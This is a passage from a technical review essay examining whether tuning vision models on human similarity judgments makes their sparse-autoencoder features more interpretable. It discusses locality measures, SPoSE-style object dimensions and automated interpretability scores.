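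The six models partly fit this pattern. The two supervised models and CLIP have the three highest THINGS scores, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 are well below them. But SigLIP, which also learned from captions, has the lowest THINGS score and is close to the bottom on localizability, so training on captions doesn't guarantee a high score on either measure. SigLIP's low scores on both are consistent with coarse-grained alignment itself mattering, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

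Among the four foundation models alone, the Pearson correlation between THINGS agreement and localizability is still 0.73, so the association doesn't come only from the gap between supervised and foundation models. But with four points, a correlation of that size often arises by chance. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models give them little statistical power and make it hard to separate properties that vary together.

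### The conflict over fine-grained similarity

Across the six models, higher NIGHTS agreement tends to go with lower localizability (a correlation of −0.41). DINOv2, for example, has the second-highest agreement and the lowest localizability. This seems to contradict the before-and-after experiment, in which tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS raised its median localizability by 15.6 points.

The narrow range of the six models' NIGHTS scores explains much of the conflict. Their scores span only 4.3 points, whereas tuning raised DINOv2's score by 8.7 points, to far above any of the six. In the tuning experiment, localizability rose by about 1.8 points for each point of NIGHTS agreement. At that rate, alignment would account for a difference of less than 8 points of localizability between the most and least aligned of the six models. The models actually differ by up to 15 points, so differences in training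 data and objectives could easily hide the effect of alignment.

A regression across the six models supports the same conclusion. Localizability falls by about 1.4 points for each additional point of NIGHTS agreement, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 3.0. The rate from the tuning experiment lies inside this interval, so the two results are statistically compatible. Adding the aligned DINOv2 as a seventh model changes the correlation from −0.41 to 0.37. This combines scores from two studies that used slightly different rules to select features, but it shows that little can be inferred about highly aligned models from the original correlation.

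The comparison is evidence against the simpler claim that NIGHTS scores can be used to pick an interpretable model from those now available. It can't show whether raising a given model's score would make its features more interpretable.

The results could also be reconciled if tuning on NIGHTS improved DINOv2's coarse-grained alignment and this made its features easier to locate. Colin and colleagues report only NIGHTS agreement for the tuned model, so this can't be ruled out, but it is not very likely. Across the six models, localizability rises by about 1.1 points for each point of THINGS agreement. At that rate, a 15.6-point gain in localizability would require tuning to raise DINOv2's THINGS agreement by about 14 points, from 42 to 56 percent. AligNet, whose training signal comes from THINGS judgments, raised agreement by only about 10 points on average in the comparison of nine models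 described earlier. Fu and colleagues also found that NIGHTS tuning lowered the THINGS agreement of the models they tested.

If the same happened to DINOv2, the experiment would count against the coarse-grained account, because the model would have become easier to interpret while its broad categories moved further from people's. Checking this would need no new participants, since the human choices already exist and the aligned model only has to process the THINGS images.

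So far, the only experiment that changed a model's alignment used fine-grained similarity judgments, while the evidence for coarse-grained alignment is entirely correlational. Increasing either kind of alignment might make features more interpretable, or both might matter less than some other change that accompanies them. One candidate is how tightly a feature is confined to a small part of the image, which Colin and colleagues found predicts interpretability better than any measure of alignment.

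## Whether alignment works by making features more local

Aligned DINOv2's features looked more confined than the original's, and people located them more accurately. Across six untuned models, Colin and colleagues found that interpretability correlates with locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap is concentrated in a small part of the image. These findings suggest that tuning makes features easier to understand by making them more local. But nobody has measured the locality of a tuned model's features, and the evidence linking locality to understanding comes mostly from comparisons between models.

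### The Hoyer measure

Colin and colleagues quantify locality with a formula known as the Hoyer measure:

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels in the heatmap, L1 is the sum of their values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squared values. H is 0 if every pixel has the same value (L1/L2 = √n) and 1 if a single pixel has all the activation (L1/L2 = 1).

The table applies the formula to some invented heatmaps of four by four pixels, so √n is 4.

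| Heatmap | L1 | L2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal: four adjacent pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Diffuse: eight pixels at 1, eight at 0.5 | 12 | 3.16 | 0.07 |
| Scattered: the four corners at 1, the rest at 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Focal, with 0.5 added to every pixel | 12 | 3.46 | 0.18 |

The scattered map scores the same as the focal one because the formula ignores where the active pixels are. In the last row, a constant background lowers the score sharply. This affects RISE heatmaps, where irrelevant pixels still get positive values because the relevant part of the image is often visible at the same time. Hoyer scores therefore depend on how researchers normalise the heatmaps.

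To get one figure per model, Colin and colleagues average H over each feature's nine most activating images, then over all the features.

### Correlations across six models

The Hoyer measure ignores where a heatmap's active pixels are, so the team also measured each heatmap's compressed file size. A smaller file suggests that the active pixels form a few solid groups rather than being scattered, because grouped pixels compress better. The table gives the correlations of both measures with interpretability.

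| | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer measure | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Compressed size | −0.64 | −0.52 | −0.88 |

All three Hoyer correlations are significant, and the one with plausibility is the only correlation in the study that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The compression results point in the same direction, but only the correlation with agreement is significant (p = 0.02). Colin and colleagues acknowledge that compression is a poor measure of locality by itself, because a uniform heatmap compresses as well as one with a single active pixel.

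The study labels these as Spearman correlations too, but like the alignment results they are probably Pearson's. If so, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation with localizability runs from 0.38 to 0.99. That range easily includes the 0.84 correlation the study found for agreement with people on THINGS, so locality isn't clearly the better predictor of where people click.

The two predictors, locality and THINGS agreement, are also hard to separate. If plausibility correlates at 0.99 with locality and at 0.85 with THINGS agreement, the two predictors must correlate with each other at between about 0.75 and 0.93. With only six models, no analysis could reliably show which of them matters.

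The data don't support the idea that the scoring of descriptions favours local features. Plausibility compares a description with square crops that cover about 18 percent of an image. A crop can contain the whole of a small pattern but only a fragment of a scene, so a correct description such as "beach" might fit it badly. But rescoring the descriptions against full images changed no model's median by more than 0.006, and the supervised models kept their lead.

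### The null results of 2023

Zimmermann and colleagues had already tested a similar idea on individual neurons and found at most a weak relationship. They reasoned that a neuron should be easier to understand if its activation peaks clearly in one place. For each neuron in their convolutional networks, they computed the average local contrast of its activation maps and compared it with how well people had done on the forced-choice test. The rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, depending on the network.

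They also tried two measures of sparseness: the fraction of positions in a unit's activation maps where it is inactive, and the fraction of images in which it is inactive everywhere. Neither was strongly related to interpretability. But the fraction of inactive images doesn't really measure locality. A unit that responds to clear sky might be inactive in most images but active across half of each image that contains it.

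These results are some evidence because the team tested about 84 units per network, enough to almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.5 between contrast and interpretability within a network. The six-model study has only six data points.

Superposition could explain why locality might matter for SAE features but not for neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on cats' ears in some images and on wheel rims in others. Its activation is local in every image, but a person looking at the images together can't tell what it represents. If a sparse autoencoder splits the neuron's activity into an ear feature and a rim feature, both are local and easy to understand. Mixed meanings could therefore hide a benefit of locality among neurons. The tests also differ, since a person can answer a forced-choice question without knowing where in the image the unit fires.

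The studies also differ in their level of analysis. Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within a network, and Colin and colleagues compared averages between networks. Average locality and average interpretability can correlate strongly across networks even if local features are no easier to understand than diffuse ones in the same model. For example, supervised training might make features both more local and more nameable through separate mechanisms. Most of the variation in localizability is within models, which a correlation between model averages can't explain.

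Colin and colleagues computed a Hoyer score for each of the 5,895 features they tested, but they report only correlations between model averages. A better test could use these data to relate each feature's locality to its own click scores and descriptions within each model. This would show whether the 2023 result also holds for SAE features.

### How tuning on NIGHTS could favour local features

The three images in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same prompt, so they share much of their content. This shared content can't help a model choose between the two candidates. It can make the choice harder, because it raises both candidates' similarity to the reference image and leaves less room for the two scores to differ.

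Take the three teapot images from the earlier example, and suppose that their shared content makes up 90 percent of each embedding's squared length, with details such as colour and spout direction making up the rest. Suppose also that the reference's details have a similarity of 0.5 to those of the chosen image and 0.1 to those of the rejected one. The overall similarities are then

- chosen image: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
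- rejected image: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

The difference is 0.04, which is less than the margin of 0.05, so the loss is still positive. If the details grow to 20 percent of the squared length, the similarities become 0.90 and 0.82, a difference of 0.08, and the loss is zero. The model has only given less weight to what the images share, without learning anything new about teapots.

If diffuse features encode the shared scene and local features encode the details, this pressure would make a model rely more on local features. It would also help explain why tuning lowers ImageNet accuracy, since the shared content includes the category. But some of the details that vary in NIGHTS, such as perspective and layout, can change the whole image.

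The loss doesn't reward locality directly either, since it depends only on the CLS token and, in one version, on an average of the patch vectors.

Evidence from tuned models is indirect. Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim relies more on the foreground than the background, but a foreground object can fill most of an image, so this does not show that its features are local. Attention maps would not establish locality either, because they show which patches the CLS token draws on, not where a patch feature activates.

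Segmentation depends on the patch vectors themselves, and Sundaram and colleagues found that tuning DINOv2 had mixed effects on it. On the ADE20K dataset, tuning raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 64.5 to 70.0 percent but lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, from 44.1 to 41.8 percent. Both measures fell on Pascal VOC and rose slightly on DAVIS. Segmentation is also a poor guide to whether people can find a feature, since its correlation with localizability across the six untuned models was −0.54.

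Tuning might also leave most features as they were and change only how much the model uses them. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's patch vectors and used it to study how CLIP adapts to new classification tasks through learned prompts. The SAE's concept activations changed only slightly, and concepts already in the original model could explain most of the improvement.

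Aligned DINOv2 may have changed more than a model given learned prompts, because it was tuned with LoRA, which changes the network's weights. The same approach would still work if DINOv2's original SAE reconstructed the tuned model's activations well. Researchers could then measure the locality of each feature before and after tuning.

### DINOv3 and locality without similarity judgments

*DINOv3* (2025) is a useful comparison because it describes an attempt to keep patch features local without using human judgments. The problem was that as training went on, the model got better at tasks that use the whole image but worse at tasks such as segmentation. Early in training, a patch's vector resembled those of nearby, related patches, but later the patch vectors grew more similar to the CLS token, which summarizes the whole image. If every patch carries that summary, an SAE feature that responds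 to it will fire almost everywhere.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses a table of the similarities between every pair of patches in an image. The loss penalises differences between the model's current table and the table from an earlier checkpoint, when the patches were still distinct. The patch vectors can change as long as the similarities between them stay close to the earlier ones.

Later work suggests that Gram anchoring preserves local information unevenly. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version anchored to a checkpoint of the original DINO. In a base-size model, this made corresponding patches much easier to match across views but had small, mixed effects on how well the patches encoded local appearance. In a large model, it improved how well deep layers encoded appearance but didn't consistently improve matching.

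Colin and colleagues call DINOv3 the encouraging exception among foundation models because it is highly capable and people can locate its features fairly well. They think its locality objective may be responsible.

Their own correlations make this less convincing. A correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility means that the six models lie almost on a straight line. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have nearly the same plausibility (0.259 and 0.260), so their Hoyer scores must also be close, differing by at most about a third of the range across the six models. Given how fast localizability rises with locality, a gap of that size would account for at most about 4 points of DINOv3's 8.6-point lead over DINOv2 in localizability. Either something else makes DINOv3's features easier to locate, or the Hoyer measure misses the kind of locality that Gram anchoring preserves.

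### Three causal accounts

If aligned DINOv2's features really are more local, at least three accounts could connect this to the higher click scores:

- human judgments → more local features → better understanding
- any further training of this kind → more local features → better understanding
- more local features → higher click scores, without better understanding

The last account needs some explanation, since random clicks score lower on focal heatmaps than on diffuse ones. Focal features can still get higher scores because people can't show with a click that they understand a diffuse feature. Suppose a feature responds to kitchens and activates across the whole room. Someone who understands this perfectly still can't predict which part of a new kitchen will be hottest, and may score little better than a random click. If a feature responds to dark round spots, the same person has an obvious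 place to click, even if they have no idea what role the spots play. A model that swapped kitchen features for spot features would get higher click scores without becoming easier to understand.

The accounts predict different results for several experiments:

| Experiment | Judgments produce locality | Any such training produces locality | Locality only helps clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune DINOv2 on NIGHTS with shuffled answers | Little change in locality or click scores | Both rise | Click scores rise only if locality does |
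| Ask people to describe aligned DINOv2's features | Better descriptions than for DINOv2 | Better descriptions than for DINOv2 | No better than for DINOv2 |
| Make DINOv2's features more local without judgments | Clicks and descriptions improve | Clicks and descriptions improve | Only clicks improve |

The before-and-after experiment had no control for the tuning itself, so existing evidence doesn't show whether the similarity judgments matter. There is more evidence on whether locality helps only with clicking. Across the six models, locality correlates with the plausibility of people's descriptions at least as strongly as with their clicks, which is hard to explain if locality only gives people a clearer target to click.

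However, click scores can rise without better descriptions. DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 is more than half of the six models' range in localizability, but only about 5 percent of their range in plausibility and 29 percent in agreement. Aligned DINOv2 could show the same pattern, because its features looked less visually rich to Colin and colleagues. People's descriptions could even agree more just because there is less to describe.

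Measuring semanticity in the tuned model is therefore the most useful next experiment for this question. It would take roughly 900 written descriptions, the number the six-model study collected for each model.

An easier analysis, using the clicks and heatmaps already collected, could test whether locality is involved at all. Researchers could compare features from DINOv2 and aligned DINOv2 that have equal Hoyer scores. Under all three accounts, the difference in click scores should mostly disappear. If it persisted, tuning would have to work in some other way, such as by making each feature respond to a more consistent pattern.

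### Human-like similarity from very coarse labels

Coarse-grained alignment, rather than locality, could still be the explanation, because the two rise together across the six models. Separating them requires models that differ in one but not the other. Mehta and Bonner (2026) may have produced such models in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*.

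They trained hundreds of networks from scratch to sort ImageNet images into between 2 and 64 broad classes. To create the classes, they found the directions in which an existing model's embeddings of the images varied most. Splitting the images at the median of the strongest direction gives two classes, and splitting them along each further direction doubles the number. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for the usual 1,000 classes.

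They then measured agreement with people using representational similarity analysis, correlating each network's table of dissimilarities between THINGS objects with a table derived from human odd-one-out choices. Networks trained on eight classes matched the human data substantially better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, and better than any pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The advantage held for 82 percent of individual objects and also appeared in three more modern architectures, including a vision transformer.

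None of these networks learned from similarity judgments. The main set of labels still drew on human knowledge, since it came from CLIP, which had learned from captions. The general trend was similar when the labels came from DINOv3, which learns from images alone. Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did, but slightly less well than one trained on the classes from CLIP.

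Coarse labels help only if they group images by something more meaningful than brightness or contrast. Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixel values matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did.

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with brain recordings and similarity judgments, so it is still unknown whether people would find the networks' features easier to understand. If people understand features that follow broad human categories, the eight-class networks' features should be easier. But a network can often tell indoor from outdoor scenes by the background, without detecting small parts such as ears or handles. Its features might therefore be more diffuse than those of a 1,000-class network and, according to the locality account, harder for people to understand.

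Within each architecture, the networks share their training images and settings and differ only in their labels, so comparing them would avoid most of the confounds in the six-model study. Researchers could train one SAE on an eight-class vision transformer and another on a 1,000-class one, then compute Hoyer scores and run the click and description tests for both. If the eight-class features were more diffuse but easier to describe, coarse-grained alignment would be the better explanation. Locality would be the better explanation if they were more diffuse and harder to describe.

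## Dimensions learned directly from similarity judgments

The studies described so far start with a trained network. An older line of work in psychology starts with similarity judgments and uses them to learn a set of dimensions that describe objects. Most of these dimensions are easy to name, such as "animate" or "made of metal". This is the strongest evidence that similarity judgments contain information about properties people have words for. But the dimensions may be easy to name because of the constraints researchers impose when learning them, rather than because of the judgments themselves. If so, the result gives less reason to expect that tuning a vision model on the judgments will make its features more interpretable.

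### From odd-one-out choices to 49 dimensions

The method is called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) sets out its assumptions. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used it to describe the 1,854 objects in THINGS in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*. They worked from 1.46 million odd-one-out choices, according to Riesenhuber's commentary, *How the mind sees the world* (2020).

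SPoSE never processes an image. It gives each object a vector of numbers, none of them below zero, and adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors. For objects i, j and k, the probability that people pick k as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Here are three objects with invented values on three dimensions:

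| Object | Wooden | Kitchen | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden spoon | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Saucepan | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Log | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product is 2.1 for the spoon and the saucepan, 1.2 for the spoon and the log, and 0 for the saucepan and the log. Exponentiating gives 8.17, 3.32 and 1, which add up to 12.49. SPoSE therefore predicts that 65 percent of people will pick the log, 27 percent the saucepan and 8 percent the spoon. The dimensions also explain the prediction, because the spoon's similarity to the saucepan comes entirely from the kitchen dimension and its similarity to the log entirely from the wooden one.

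Training minimises the following sum, which *VICE* (2022), a paper on a later Bayesian version of the method, also sets out:

−log(probability of all the observed choices) + λ × (sum of all the values in all the vectors)

The second term is a sparsity penalty. In the example, the saucepan is the only metal object, so its metal value adds nothing to any of the three dot products. Reducing that value from 1.0 to 0 leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty by λ. In the full dataset, the saucepan also appears alongside knives and coins, and its metal value improves those predictions. A value stays above zero only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty, and a dimension on which almost every object has fallen to zero can be removed. Hebart and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49.

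This simple task reveals many properties. Hebart and colleagues' explanation, relayed in *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020), is that people comparing two objects mentally sample the contexts in which they might find or use them. The third object in each triplet is also random, so the property that matters changes from trial to trial. A spoon goes with a saucepan when the third object is a log, but it might go with the log when the third object is a cloud.

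### Whether people understand the dimensions

Hebart and colleagues asked people to name the dimensions from example images, and most dimensions received consistent labels. Some are categories, such as "building", while others concern use ("can contain", "flammable") or composition ("made of wood"). They also asked people to rate objects along the dimensions, and could predict similarity from the ratings.

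The rating task is the harder of the two, because someone who finds a plausible name for nine or ten pictures but is wrong about what they have in common will tend to rate new objects wrongly. *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* repeated the rating task with crowdworkers and images that had not been used to build the dimensions. After some training, the workers rated each image on all 49 dimensions. The researchers then calculated similarities from the ratings and compared them with similarities measured separately from odd-one-out choices. The correlation was 0.80 for 48 new images of THINGS objects and 0.84 for 48 images of objects not in THINGS.

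These correlations are high for people who had only examples to guide them. But they measure agreement across the 49 dimensions as a set, and a few broad dimensions such as "animate" and "food-related" could account for much of it. People might misunderstand some of the narrower dimensions without lowering the correlations by much.

The approach also works outside THINGS. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied similar modelling to more than 1.8 million judgments about 600 photographs of materials such as stone and fabric. It produced 36 interpretable dimensions, many of which describe surface appearance ("green", "repetitive") instead of categories or uses.

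### How the constraints choose the axes

Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, as in the example of the dog, the fern and the lizard. A wooden axis and an axis that mixes wooden and kitchen therefore fit the choices equally well, so SPoSE's two constraints have to determine which one it learns.

Non-negativity rules out most rotations. Without the metal dimension, the log is at (1.2, 0) and the saucepan at (0, 1.4). A rotation of 45 degrees would move the log to (0.85, 0.85) and the saucepan to (−0.99, 0.99), which is not allowed because it has a negative value. Two vectors at right angles in a plane can both avoid negative values only if each lies along an axis, so one purely wooden object and one object purely for the kitchen are enough to fix these two axes.

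If every object were a little of both, small rotations would still be possible, and the sparsity penalty would determine which one is learned. The log adds 1.2 to the penalized sum when it lies on an axis, but 1.7 when it lies halfway between two axes. The sum is therefore smallest when the axes run through groups of similar objects, and people can usually name such a group.

The developers chose the constraints to make the dimensions interpretable. The 2019 paper makes the values non-negative so that each can be read as the degree to which some aspect of meaning is present. It draws on earlier work in which sparse, positive word vectors had produced dimensions that correspond to categories.

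Multidimensional scaling, an older technique, lacks the constraints. It arranges objects in a space so that distances match similarity ratings, and any rotation of the result fits equally well. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI models' similarity ratings of 360 photographs of rocks. To compare the axes with properties such as lightness and grain size, they first had to rotate the space to match people's ratings of those properties. For GPT-4o, the rotated axes correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red-green hue. Using ten dimensions instead of eight raised the correlation for hue to 0.80. The similarity ratings already contained information about hue, but it was spread over several axes, and finding it required human ratings of hue.

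### How many dimensions there are

If the judgments determined the dimensions, different methods should arrive at roughly the same set. The number varies considerably, however:

| Method | Choices | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, 2020 | 1.46 million | 49 |
| SPoSE, later version | 4.7 million | 66 |
| VICE | 4.7 million | 68 |
| SRF | 4.7 million | 35 |

More data probably explains the rise from 49 dimensions to the 66 in *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, but it can't explain the 35 in the last row. Those come from Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), which Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. SRF's 35 dimensions predict 63.97 percent of people's choices, and SPoSE's 66 predict 64.12 percent.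 Because the two are almost equally accurate, the judgments don't show whether food, for example, should be one dimension or several.

SRF starts from a finished table of similarities, which may come from people, brain recordings or a network. It looks for a non-negative matrix W, with one row per object, such that W multiplied by its own transpose reproduces the table. To choose the number of dimensions, it hides some entries of the table, fits W to the rest and checks how well W predicts the hidden ones. Too few dimensions merge separate properties, and too many split single properties or fit noise.

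In simulations where the true dimensions were known, SRF recovered them accurately when each object belonged to only a few, and less accurately as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping. A non-negative method can thus find the right axes if the data have a sparse structure. With real data, SRF found between 2 and 268 dimensions depending on the dataset, and the dimensions were stable across runs from different random starts. This stability is reassuring, but it shows only that one set of constraints consistently produces the same answer.

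### The same method applied to a network

A direct way to test how much the human judgments contribute is to replace them and keep the constraints. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) replaced them with choices computed from VGG-16, trained as an ImageNet classifier. For each triplet of images, they used the dot products of the network's activations in the second-to-last layer to determine the odd one out. They generated 20 million such choices about 24,102 images of the THINGS objects, then applied VICE to these and to the 4.7 million human choices.

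The network's choices gave 70 dimensions, and people's choices gave 68. Twelve participants labelled the network's dimensions, and many of their labels, such as "food-related", "round", "green" and "stringy", would also suit a human dimension. Two experts then judged whether each dimension in both sets was mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what a thing is or what it is for) or a mixture. They couldn't decide for 6 of the network's dimensions and 5 of the human ones.

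The two sets differed much more in content. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed, while a much larger share of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions.

The experts also rated whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable. They found the human dimensions more interpretable than those of all five networks. Weighted by importance, uninterpretable ones made up 3.8 percent of the human dimensions and 8.0 percent of VGG-16's. The experts did not know which dimensions came from people, but they worked in the laboratory that ran the study and might have recognised some of the human ones, since Hebart's team had published a similar set in 2020.

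Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the interpretability comes from the constraints. VGG-16's similarities correlate only moderately with people's (0.55), yet the experts could interpret dimensions that make up over 90 percent of its description by weight. Using human judgments instead raises that share only slightly. VGG-16 had some human influence because it learned from human-made category labels, but it had not been tuned to similarity judgments. However, Mahner and colleagues conclude from the uninterpretable dimensions that making embeddings sparse and non-negative does not guarantee interpretability. This counts against *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, a 2026 paper on models that process both images and text, which describes the two constraints as "ensuring" interpretability.

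### Labels that fit only the strongest images

The labels also overstated how human-like the network was. Mahner and colleagues checked the labels using heatmaps of the image regions that drive a dimension, synthetic images that maximise it, and photographs edited to change a colour, a shape or a background. All three of these standard techniques broadly supported the labels.

Problems appeared only when the team paired each human dimension with the most similar network dimension. The best pairs correlated at about 0.8, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. In one pair, both dimensions seemed to represent animals, but the network's was low for some images of animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects. In another, the human dimension covered string-like things, while the network's also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and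 curved.

People had named the network's dimensions by looking at images with high values. The labels fit those images well, and the mistakes were in images with lower values. The description test in the six-model study has the same weakness, because participants see only images that strongly activate a feature. A feature could score high on plausibility as "animal" even if it also responds to cages in images that participants don't see.

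### Predicting the human dimensions from network features

Networks may contain the information needed to reconstruct human dimensions even if they don't organise images along those dimensions. In the high-throughput study, researchers used linear regression to predict each image's values on the 49 SPoSE dimensions from the activations of 53 networks, then calculated similarities from the predicted values. For 52 of the networks, these similarities matched human similarity better than those from two standard methods that use the network's features directly. On the two sets of 48 new images, the best single network reached a correlation of 0.86, slightly above what people achieved with their own ratings.

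The method did badly on sets drawn from a single category, such as animals or furniture. Its correlations on these sets never exceeded 0.54, and the standard methods usually did better. The random THINGS triplets seldom require distinctions within a category. Even if the 49 dimensions could be built into a network, they would help people understand how it separates furniture from animals more than how it separates one chair from another.

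One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the networks could be fitted just as well to 49 arbitrary dimensions, or to shuffled values. A fit to shuffled values should fail on new images, because the values would be unrelated to what the images show. Arbitrary dimensions are a more serious problem. If a linear regression can predict the 49 SPoSE dimensions, rotating its weights lets it predict any rotation of those dimensions equally well overall, including rotations that produce dimensions nobody could name. The result therefore shows that the networks contain the information behind the human dimensions, but not that the networks' features correspond to those dimensions.

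### Keeping only the features that match people

Pruning keeps some of a network's own features and discards the rest, so that distances based on the remaining features agree better with human judgments. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) describes earlier work in which keeping only 20 percent of the units in one layer of VGG-19 raised the share of variance the layer explained in similarity judgments about animals from 61 to 75 percent.

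The remaining features respond to the same patterns as strongly as before. As with gLocal, alignment with human similarity judgments increases, but the features become no easier or harder to understand.

Bavaresco and colleagues argue that pruning can make the feature space as a whole more interpretable, since it leaves fewer features to examine and researchers can apply explanation techniques to them. They pruned a network separately for animals, fruits, vegetables, vehicles and furniture, and found that pruning kept different features for each category. Within a category, the features that best predicted judgments about very similar objects also differed from those that best predicted judgments about less similar ones. Such a network may therefore have no single set of features that matches human judgments in every comparison, and a person would need to know which subset applies.

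Researchers could also use pruning to test the expected link between human-like similarity and interpretability within a single model. They could run the click and description tests on the features that pruning keeps and on those it discards. If the kept features were easier to understand, differences in training or architecture could not explain the result, because both sets come from the same model.

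### Why tuning does not inherit the result

SPoSE represents 1,854 objects with 49 dimensions. The dimensions are clear because the similarity judgments contain information about nameable properties, and because the sparsity and non-negativity constraints align the axes with those properties. Tuning a vision model supplies the judgments but not the constraints, since none of the losses used by DreamSim, gLocal and AligNet requires the model's features to be sparse or non-negative.

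AligNet comes closest, since it uses VICE to estimate how likely people are to choose each pair. But it trains the model only on these probabilities, which would be the same if VICE's axes were rotated into an uninterpretable mixture, so the training doesn't convey what makes VICE's dimensions readable.

In the interpretability experiments, sparse autoencoders add the missing sparsity after training, and they do so equally for tuned and untuned models. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain why people located aligned DINOv2's features more accurately than the original's. SPoSE can't explain it either, because its dimensions describe whole objects, while the autoencoder's features activate on image patches. A dimension such as "flammable" has no specific location in an image that a person could click.

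Human choices produced slightly clearer dimensions than network choices under the same constraints, so tuning a model to bring its similarities closer to people's might also make the dimensions extracted from them clearer. Researchers could test this by applying SRF or VICE to DINOv2's similarities before and after AligNet tuning and asking people to name the resulting dimensions. If the dimensions were easier to name after tuning, people could more easily understand how the tuned model arranges images. The test would not show whether the features inside the model had changed, because SRF and VICE use only the similarities.

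## Automated interpretability scores

Testing features with human participants is slow and expensive, which may be why nobody has published a test of more than one tuned model. The 2023 study of nine models cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. Automated scores replace the participants with a model of image similarity, so researchers could compare hundreds of aligned and unaligned models for little more than the cost of computing time. But the best-known score uses a similarity model trained on the same human judgments as aligned DINOv2, so it could give aligned DINOv2 a higher score even if people don't understand its features.

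### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice test, in which people see a unit's strongest and weakest images and choose which of two new photographs also activates it. Their machine interpretability score (MIS) replaces the person's choice with a calculation:

- s(q, E) = average similarity between a new photograph q and the nine images in a set E
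- Δ(q) = s(q, strongest images) − s(q, weakest images)
- p = sigmoid(α × [Δ(right photograph) − Δ(wrong photograph)])
- MIS = average of p over 20 tasks with different images

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and α sets how confident the predictions are. For a unit that responds to stripes, one task might look like this (with invented similarities):

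| New photograph | Similarity to strongest images | Similarity to weakest images | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (right) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen (wrong) | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.05 |

The difference between the two Δ values is 0.30. The paper gives α as 0.16, which would make p 0.51. With that value, p could never exceed 0.65, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. Since the published scores are mostly above 0.8, the calculation probably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it, which would make p 0.87.

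α is the only part of the score that the team fitted to interpretability data, using 5 percent of the units people had already judged.

### Agreement with people

In the nine-model study, a unit's MIS correlates at 0.80 with the share of people who chose correctly for that unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the highest possible correlation is about 0.82, because each human score comes from only about 30 responses.

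They also tested whether MIS could predict human performance on untested units. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the forced-choice test to 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between MIS and human performance was 0.85, although selecting extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

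When scores are averaged over each model's units, the correlation is 0.98, but much of this probably comes from differences in difficulty between experimental settings. The averages cover 14 conditions because the 2023 study tested two of its nine models in several settings, and in the standard setting all nine scored around 80 percent. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also reach 0.98 and 0.99 at this level, even though their correlations across individual units are only about 0.5 and 0.7. A high correlation between averages therefore doesn't show that a score can detect a modest difference between two models, such as a network before and after tuning.

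The MIS shares the main weakness of the forced-choice test, which is that elimination can produce the right answer. For example, a unit's strongest images might have nothing in common while its weakest images all show blue sky. The right photograph could have a similarity of 0.25 to both sets, and the wrong one, another picture of the sky, a similarity of 0.25 to the strongest images and 0.65 to the weakest. The two Δ values would be 0 and −0.40, and p would be 0.92, even though nobody could say what activates the unit.

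### Results across 835 models

The MIS takes less than an hour per model on one graphics processor, so the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that testing people at that scale would cost over a billion dollars.

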